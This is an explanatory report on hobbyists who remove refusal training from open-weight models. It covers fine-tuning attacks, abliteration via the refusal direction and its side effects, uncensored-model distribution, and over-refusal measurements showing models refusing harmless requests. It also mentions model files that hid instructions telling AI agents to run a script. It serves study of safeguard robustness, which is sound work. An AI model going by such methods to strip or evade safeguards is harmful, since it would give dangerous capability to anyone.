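# Hobbyist communities that strip safeguards from open-weight AI models

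## What are open-weight models and their safeguards?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained numerical parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Companies including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published language models this way, usually after training them to decline requests that the company judges harmful. Loosely organised hobbyists download the models, remove the trained refusals and post the altered versions, which they call "uncensored" models. How much this matters depends largely on how much capability the hobbyists add to what the developer had already released, and on whether they could train a dangerous model themselves.

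### What the weights contain

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how a training algorithm sets the weights automatically. The algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. After enough training, the weights encode patterns of grammar, chemistry, programming and whatever else the examples contained. The file a developer publishes is mostly a very long list of these weights.

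Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of text until the model predicts well what comes next. Predicting the next line of a computer program is hard without some internal representation of what the program does, so pretraining produces most of the model's knowledge and a good deal of its skill. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting pretrained model does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce five more, because questions often appear in lists, as in exam papers.

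After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant. They fine-tune it on examples of instructions followed well, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automated check. The model also learns to refuse at this stage. Some of the training examples are harmful requests, and the model is rewarded for declining them. This changes its weights so that it also declines similar requests that were not in the training set.

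Models gain abilities in pretraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains now come increasingly from later training. More important for hobbyists, refusal training changes whether a model answers but generally leaves in place the knowledge it would have used. A developer who doesn't want a model to have certain knowledge does better to keep it out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says it did some of this with its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

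People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what users get. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves that term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A hobbyist can therefore modify the finished model but doesn't get the information needed to recreate it. Licences do little to prevent modification. DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 carry the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Meta's licences prohibit some uses, but Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these custom terms.

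### Which safeguards travel with a download

When someone uses ChatGPT, the text goes to OpenAI's computers, where the model is only one part of a larger system. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model. The model may refuse the request, and if it answers, another filter may block the answer. The user also has an account, so the company can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban people. When its staff find a weakness in these safeguards, they can fix it for every user at once.

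Somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home gets only the trained refusals from that list, because the other safeguards are software and staff on the company's side. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, filtering and banning all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, but the user decides whether to switch it on. AISI says the trained refusals are often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

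Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where people publish model files, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual users. But deletion does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Developers can release fixes, but nobody has to install them. AISI also counts this permanence among the advantages of open weights, because a business can build on a downloaded model that the supplier cannot change or withdraw. AISI adds that the business's data never leaves its own machines. It is hard to see how anyone could keep the benefit of permanence without the risk, since both exist because the supplier cannot control downloaded copies.

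### Tricking a model and changing it

Jailbreaking means writing a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have stopped. It leaves the weights unchanged and works for only one conversation. It may fail if the wording changes slightly, and on a hosted service it may stop working as soon as the company notices.

People remove a model's refusals by altering its weights, either through fine-tuning or through abliteration, an edit that suppresses the internal signal linked to refusal. The change lasts because they save the altered weights as a new file. Anyone can then download that file and get answers to plainly worded questions, without the skill needed to make the change.

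Most published safety tests deal with jailbreaks. The fullest recent example is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI tried prompt-based attacks but did not test any copy of the model with its refusals removed. It acknowledges this and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Testing after deliberate tampering would come closer to the worst case, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such testing as uncommon, and it remains unclear how to do it rigorously.

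### What a model can do and what it will do

CAISI measured each model's capability ceiling and its compliance rate separately. The capability ceiling is the best a model can do on a task, and the compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers. To find the ceiling of the American closed models, CAISI used versions with the outer filters switched off, because a blocked attempt would otherwise have looked like a lack of ability. To measure compliance, it switched the filters back on and tested the models in roughly the form the public uses.

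GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. A single compliance rate for a model can therefore mislead badly, because the rate depends on the subject and on how the user frames the request.

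A model's effective capability, or what a user gets in practice, is roughly its ceiling multiplied by its compliance. Suppose a model completes 60% of a certain kind of harmful task when it tries, but answers only 10% of the requests. A user then gets a useful result about 6% of the time. If a hobbyist edits the weights so that the model answers 95% of requests, the figure rises almost tenfold to 57%, though the ceiling has not changed. If the original model had already answered 90% of requests, the same edit would have raised the figure only from 54% to 57%. GLM-5.2 refused none of those ten exploit tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

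The formula is crude. It assumes that the user asks only once. A persistent user will get more out of the original model than the formula predicts, so the hobbyist contributes less. The formula also treats every answer as equally good. CAISI measured how much relevant detail the replies contained and found that jailbreaks often reduced it for GLM-5.2. Altering the weights can also damage the model, which lowers the ceiling itself.

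### How far open models trail closed ones

Hobbyists modify models that developers have already released, so how capable the best uncensored model is depends first on how capable the best open-weight model is. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are very good. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on general ability. The other most important Chinese families are Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and the newest American contender is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. Hobbyists also care about much smaller models, such as Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for a home computer's memory. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model has 3 trillion parameters, which take up three terabytes at one byte each.

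Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first performed as well. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On hacking tasks, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

CAISI based its overall comparison on item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. A single scale hides where a model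 is weak, but CAISI's separate scores (percentages, higher is better) show this.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hard security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
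| ExploitBench (building exploits for a browser engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 matches the closed models on the exam questions, though all the models score so high that these tests could hardly show a difference. It is well behind on long practical work. PortBench is the most informative row because CAISI keeps that test private, so developers cannot have trained on it. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of its own. For judging misuse risk, the practical tasks probably deserve more weight than the exams.

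Other estimates of the general gap are somewhat smaller. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The most recent estimate, from December 3, is in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He took each open-weight model's score on a different index and looked back to the first publicly available closed model that had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind when he wrote, because a month had passed. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

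Raschka's figures do not show open-weight models steadily catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, closer than DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) or Kimi K3 (95 days) were at theirs. He also points out that the companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the true lag is probably longer. The comparison also depends heavily on the index used. In October, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used ranking. That same week, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index.

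The delay is most useful for hacking ability, because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities with the help of the best closed models before similar ability is available without safeguards. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated network attacks, including a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's own hacking index to reach the estimate in its title. The tests differ, so the two results do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

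AISI was also careful about what its result could predict. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and no open-weight model it had tested had yet matched them. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

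## Who strips safeguards, and why?

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that the copy's creator had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found the same person still offering other altered models there a month later. The community behind such models formed a few years ago around much weaker ones, and its best-known early defence does not mention hacking.

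### From GPT-4chan to automated removal

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a free pretrained model, on posts from a 4chan board where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He then used the model to run bots that posted on the same board, posing as people. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, reports that the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, whose staff restricted access and then blocked it entirely. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

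GPT-J had never been trained to refuse, so Kilcher had no safeguards to remove. The argument that followed was still much the same as the later one over uncensored models. Kilcher called the project a "prank" and asked his critics to name one concrete harm that existing models couldn't have caused just as well. The Gradient replied that a ready-made hate-speech model saves work for anyone who wants to build a harassment bot, and that a few days without documented harm prove very little. Kilcher accepted that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. He also pointed out that his model beat GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, but both models did worse than random guessing.

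Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a letter condemning him. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes the letter, which called the bots "a clear example of irresponsible practice". It also quotes Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who opposed the unrestricted release but said a mass letter against one independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

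Hobbyists began publishing what are now called uncensored models in 2023. Developers had trained early open chat models on ChatGPT's answers, so the models also learned its refusals. In his essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford explained that he deleted the refusals, along with answers he considered biased, from this training data and repeated the fine-tuning on the rest. He wrote the essay because people kept asking how he had done it, and he opened it with a defence of the practice.

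In 2024 the AI researcher Andy Arditi and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. Hobbyists turned this finding into abliteration, a way to remove safeguards without retraining the model, but they still had to understand the model's internals fairly well. In November 2025 people began using Heretic, a program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates the work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May et al., 2026), a survey by the company 10a Labs, found that the monthly output of new uncensored models nearly quadrupled after Heretic's release.

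### People who alter models and people who repackage them

Garcia and colleagues found that only 24% of people who alter models also repackage them for easier use, which mostly means quantising them so that they run on ordinary computers. Most people who alter models have published exactly one. The researchers found no sign that alterers and repackagers coordinate. Repackagers use whatever is public, and some accept requests.

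Many repackagers don't seem to care much about refusals. One of the busiest is a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, 6% of them uncensored. A community of about 4,000 people converts models for Apple computers. Another prolific account, however, deliberately picked models with words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions. These examples don't suggest a common ideology, but a file from the student works just as well for a criminal as one from a committed opponent of safeguards.

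### What users want from the models

People who use uncensored models leave fewer traces than those who make them. The best evidence about users comes from 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that Garcia and colleagues found to use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16% and document-processing tools 16%. Only 92 programs were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and these attracted little attention from other users. That count probably understates interest in these uses, since people who chat with a fictional character at home have no reason to publish code.

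Hartford emphasizes fiction and role-play. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*, and many models refuse to help. He calls erotic role-play a "legitimate, fair, and legal use". One reader commented beneath the essay that Hartford could argue about justice all he liked, but "we know you just wanna erp", meaning erotic role-play. Even if accepted, the argument supports a narrower change than the one hobbyists make. A novelist's need for a murder scene doesn't justify a model that also gives working instructions for making a bomb, and removing refusals wholesale allows both.

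Security testers break into systems with the owners' permission, so they ask for much the same things as criminals do. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. He also told Stokel-Walker that the models were "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He said determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but that this was different from distributing the result to everyone. Testers may need unrestricted models less than they think, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, which stated no malicious purpose.

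People who care about privacy run models at home so that no company sees their conversations. Privacy is a good reason to want open weights but a weak one to want an uncensored model, because the original model is just as private on the same computer. It becomes a stronger reason when people want to ask private questions that models tend to refuse, such as frank ones about drugs.

Others are curious. Julien Guézennec, a French web developer who teaches courses on AI, puts the same question to Claude and to one of Hartford's Dolphin models in front of a class. He writes in *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) that the two answers show the class what alignment is, which is the training that gives a model its values and limits. This is hard to object to. His guide is for a PC with a modest graphics card, and such a demonstration would work with a model too weak to be much use for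 anything dangerous.

### Companies and criminals

Companies have funded hobbyists from early on. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded Hartford's work, 404 Media reported, on the grounds that people behind such projects often lack the resources to finish or maintain them. Later Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models over the web, commissioned an uncensored model from him. Volunteers repackaged that model 73 times. Garcia and colleagues found 77 GitHub programs that used either the model or Venice's service, including at least one copy of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

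Some companies now sell refusal removal as their whole product. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up whose AI "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the same month. Customers of such a service don't need a powerful computer or any technical skill, but the company could in principle monitor and ban them.

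Hobbyists differ from criminals mostly in intent, which is hard to infer from a file. Garcia and colleagues classed 25% of the GitHub programs as explicitly malicious. That category included tools for hacking and fraud, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is a much looser test. They classed the other 75% as ambiguous and none as harmless. A language model sorted the programs and no human checked a sample, so the 25% is at best a rough estimate.

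Hobbyists can also be victims. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes five malicious model pages on Hugging Face, at least four of which had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Two hid a Windows trojan, and the other three hid instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. This trick is easy because people looking for an uncensored model already expect to get it from a stranger with an odd username.

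### The objection to "censorship"

Weidmann and many others in the scene call a model's safety training "censorship". When someone complained about one of Hartford's models in a Hugging Face discussion titled *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, most replies were jokes, but one supporter wrote that "The people should have the freedom to choose their own values". Hartford makes this case at more length in an essay. He thought the ChatGPT-derived models followed American popular culture and leaned liberal, and wrote that "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model." It is reasonable to object to a few companies in California setting the values of everybody's software. But Hartford had also deleted answers that he thought were biased, and he doesn't address in the essay a reader's question about how he could identify them without putting in a bias of his own.

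His next argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says a model shouldn't argue with its owner any more than a car or a knife does. This works well against refusals that protect only the user, but badly where the answer could hurt other people. Cars are also an awkward example, because many laws restrict what drivers do with them. Hartford later asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal and published it, including its point that his essay neglected the risk of misuse. He found validity on both sides but said his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct".

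Hartford does not think every model should be uncensored. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions. This is hard to reconcile with the Venice.ai commission, since Venice offers the resulting model as a web service. Publishing an uncensored model on Hugging Face also goes well beyond deciding what runs on one's own computer.

He also made an argument he called composability, which was that anyone who wants to build their own values into a model needs to start from one that follows instructions but has no values of its own. That may be technically sensible, but if it were a common motive, we would expect people to add new limits after removing the old ones. Garcia and colleagues traced what became of uncensored models and describe copies, mergers with other models and applications. They don't mention anyone adding limits back, although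 they weren't looking for it.

Not everyone in technical communities agreed with Hartford. In *Much ado about censored*, a comment posted on the Linux news site LWN in May 2023, roc (2023) listed requests such as help with making poison or hacking all the world's computers. Roc admitted that deciding where to put guardrails was awkward, but said that having none "does not sound good to me". Roc added that government rules might be better than corporate ones, though many people who fear corporate guardrails like that idea no better.

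### How often models refuse harmless requests

The most practical complaint is that models refuse harmless requests, and this one can be measured. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and had other language models judge the replies. They calculated the share of harmless prompts that each model refused and the share of harmful prompts that drew unsafe content. The table gives some results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

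| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The complaint was fair for some models. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused one in nine of OR-Bench's prompts, including a request for help with a website for debate and free speech. It also stiffly refused a user who had only written about being proud to be Jewish. OR-Bench overstates how common the problem is in ordinary use, because its prompts were chosen as likely to cause mistakes. On XSTest, another test of this kind, the same model's rate was 4.22%.

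But Qwen-2.5-7B hardly ever refused a harmless prompt and almost never gave an unsafe answer to a harmful one. Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). A user frustrated by Llama's false refusals could therefore switch to a better-calibrated model and keep the useful ones.

Hobbyists' choice of models also suggests that false alarms aren't their main motive. On Garcia and colleagues' figures, Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the uncensored files on Hugging Face, although Llama refused harmless prompts far more often. If false alarms were driving the work, Qwen should have attracted much less of it. The survey attributes Qwen's popularity to its wide use. This evidence is limited because hobbyists have worked on newer Qwen models than the ones in the audit, and OR-Bench may miss subjects on which refusals annoy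 people, such as Chinese politics.

The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Nous Research, includes an often-cited test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals. Nous's own Hermes 4 scored 57.1, against 17.67 for GPT-4o, 11.34 for GPT-5 and 4.79 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The results show that gpt-oss is very strict, but they don't show how many of the refusals were mistakes, because Nous chose prompts that models tend to refuse and did not limit them to harmless ones.

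Neither test included a model from 2026, so how well the complaint applies to the models that hobbyists alter today is unknown.

### Weidmann's defence and Arditi's doubts

Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. He is right that it teaches the model no new skill, but it can still greatly raise effective capability if the original model was skilled and refused often. 何 reports that Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The GitHub survey only weakly supports this, since general chatbots were the largest group there, though chatting isn't malicious either. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of stripped models do not outweigh the risks, especially as the maker loses control of a model once it is released.

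Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, said he feels "a bit torn". He would like a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with almost every limit removed, and he wants researchers to study how users could customise a model without stripping out all of its safeguards. Nous has moved slightly in this direction. It wants its models to refuse less, but its test counted a refusal as the right response in three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. Anyone who downloads a model that keeps some refusals can still abliterate it.

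## How does removing refusals work?

Removing refusals takes little work because the model's weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses. A hobbyist only has to undo the refusal training by fine-tuning, or block its effect by abliteration.

### Fine-tuning without refusals

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce replies like the samples it is trained on. Hartford's early uncensored models never learned to refuse because their samples contained no refusals. In October 2023, two research groups reported that very little extra training undid the extensive safety training Meta had given Llama 2-Chat before release.

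In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful examples. They gave each model 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share of replies with the worst score from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. OpenAI had not released that model's weights, but it let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to 80%.

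The ten examples did not overlap with the test, so the models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but Qi and colleagues concluded that this training makes only "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of ordinary, harmless instructions, the share of its replies that received the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Llama 2-Chat's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They suggest that the models may lose some of their safety training during fine-tuning, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. A hobbyist who only wants a model that writes better stories may therefore unknowingly publish a less safe one.

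The other group, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, worked on the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion parameters. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that they spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Their version refused five of 783 harmful requests, compared with 744 for Meta's. Its scores on two general tests hardly changed. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left Meta's weights unchanged, so the model kept what it had already learned. It also refused copyright questions less often, although the training examples did not cover them. The researchers chose not to release the model or their training data.

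*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers one explanation for why so little training is enough to remove refusals. A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Those tokens largely determine whether the model refuses, and the training changes much less of what would come later in an answer. This may be due more to the usual training methods than to the nature of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different way of ordering the training that suppressed unsafe wording about three times as strongly in total, including well into the reply.

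### The refusal direction

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which each layer updates. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern in which the numbers rise and fall together. Earlier work had found directions that corresponded to sentiment, humour and the language of a text.

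In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to refusal. They studied 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used the difference between its average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones to find a single direction.

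They then suppressed or added that direction while the models were running. Without either change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

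The yoga result is more convincing than the suppression result. Suppressing a direction might stop refusals only by breaking something else that refusal depends on. But adding the same direction also produced refusals where there had been none, so it is probably part of what controls them.

Arditi and colleagues also showed that a permanent edit to the weights, which hobbyists now call abliteration, has exactly the same effect as suppressing the direction every time the model runs. They put the cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Unlike the fine-tuning that Lermen and colleagues used, the edit requires no examples of harmful answers.

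The edit worked better on some models than others, so the "single direction" in the paper's title does not fully explain refusal, even in the models the paper tested. On a separate test, the edited Qwen 72B complied with 78% of harmful requests. The edited Llama 2-Chat 70B complied with only 4.4% when it ran with its default instructions, which included explicit safety guidelines.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of what it does, but say it could represent something like "harm" or "danger". Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In their experiments, a model could still internally represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. An uncensored model may therefore answer requests that it still represents as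 harmful.

### Why the edit has side effects

Suppose a model's internal activity is just two numbers, (4, 3), and its refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of activity along that direction is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The edit subtracts 4.8 times the direction, which is (2.88, 3.84), from (4, 3), leaving (1.12, −0.84). Nothing remains along the refusal direction, because 1.12 × 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.

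But both numbers have changed. If another part of the model used the first number to estimate an investment's risk, it would now receive 1.12 instead of 4. The subtraction removes everything along the refusal direction, including any part of another concept that overlaps with it. If the refusal direction had been (0, 1), the result would have been (4, 0), leaving the first number unchanged.

Most knowledge survives because the edit doesn't change activity at right angles to the refusal direction. In the example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to it, and the activity along that direction is 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 1.4 before the edit and 1.12 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.6 = 1.4 afterwards. The edit removes one of the two dimensions here, but in a model with 5,000 dimensions it would leave 4,999.

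The edit affects every input, including those the original model would have answered. A harmless request might produce the activity (4, −2.5), whose component along the refusal direction is only 0.4. The edit removes that component, leaving (3.76, −2.82). This is a much smaller change than before, but it could still alter the output when two options are almost equally likely.

Arditi and colleagues saw signs of such overlap. Their edited models did about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, but consistently worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Among the largest models in each family, scores fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Damage is roughly to be expected there, because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

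### More than one direction

Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions that controlled refusal while changing little else, instead of using a difference between averages. For Gemma 2 9B, suppressing the averaged direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while suppressing theirs cut it to 56.7. Some of the damage evidently came from a crude choice of direction, but a better choice did not eliminate it.

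They also found more than one refusal direction in every model they tested. Some models had as many as five, all at right angles to one another, and any blend of the five also controlled refusal. The researchers call such a set a cone. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support cones with more dimensions, possibly because they use more numbers to represent each token. The 14-billion-parameter version uses 5,120, compared with 1,536 for the smallest one tested.

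Another finding from Wollschläger and colleagues matters more for side effects. When they suppressed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. Two directions at right angles ought to be independent, as in the two-number example, but that example ends after one subtraction. A real model passes the result through many more layers, which mix the numbers in complicated ways. Even an edit that looks clean in the layer where someone makes it can therefore change something unrelated in later layers.

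The researchers then applied a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if suppressing one leaves the other as strong as before throughout the model. Several refusal directions passed this test, which is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate mechanisms, though one edit can disable enough of them to make a model comply.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal and related responses, including replies to questions too vague to answer and to requests beyond a model's abilities. Each type had its own direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both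 harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

Suppressing the safety direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues did this, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. An uncensored model that writes malware may therefore still decline other requests, such as one to describe its childhood.

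### Changed decisions where nothing was refused

If the edit affects every input, an abliterated model might behave differently on tasks unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with stock picking. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read reports from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then bet on whether a share on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall. It also rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence arguing against its decision.

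Fafuła, an independent researcher, compared a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 and a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with abliterated copies made by the same hobbyist. The task covered 60 shares over 18 weeks with five attempts at each decision, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

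| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals. Fafuła had registered this prediction before collecting the data. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The Polish market's rise during the period cannot explain the gap, because both models in each pair received identical evidence. The abliterated models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 and 10.3 points.

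All four models gave valid answers every time, so the edit had not simply broken them. None showed any skill at picking shares, with or without its refusals.

The other results are less solid. Fafuła emphasizes that confidence moved in opposite directions, but Gemma's average barely moved. The change was clearer in the share of its decisions with confidence at 0.60 or below, which rose from 16% to 30%. However, he chose that threshold after seeing the data, because his registered one captured almost no decisions. He also chose the list of uncertainty words after the run, so he treats that result as exploratory.

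Fafuła tested one task in one language, with models from one hobbyist whose method is not fully public. He acknowledges that the edit may have made the models more positive or agreeable in general, without specifically affecting their financial judgement. He also did not compare them with models edited to a similar degree along an unrelated direction, so it is hard to know whether removing refusal causes optimism or whether any edit of that size would shift decisions.

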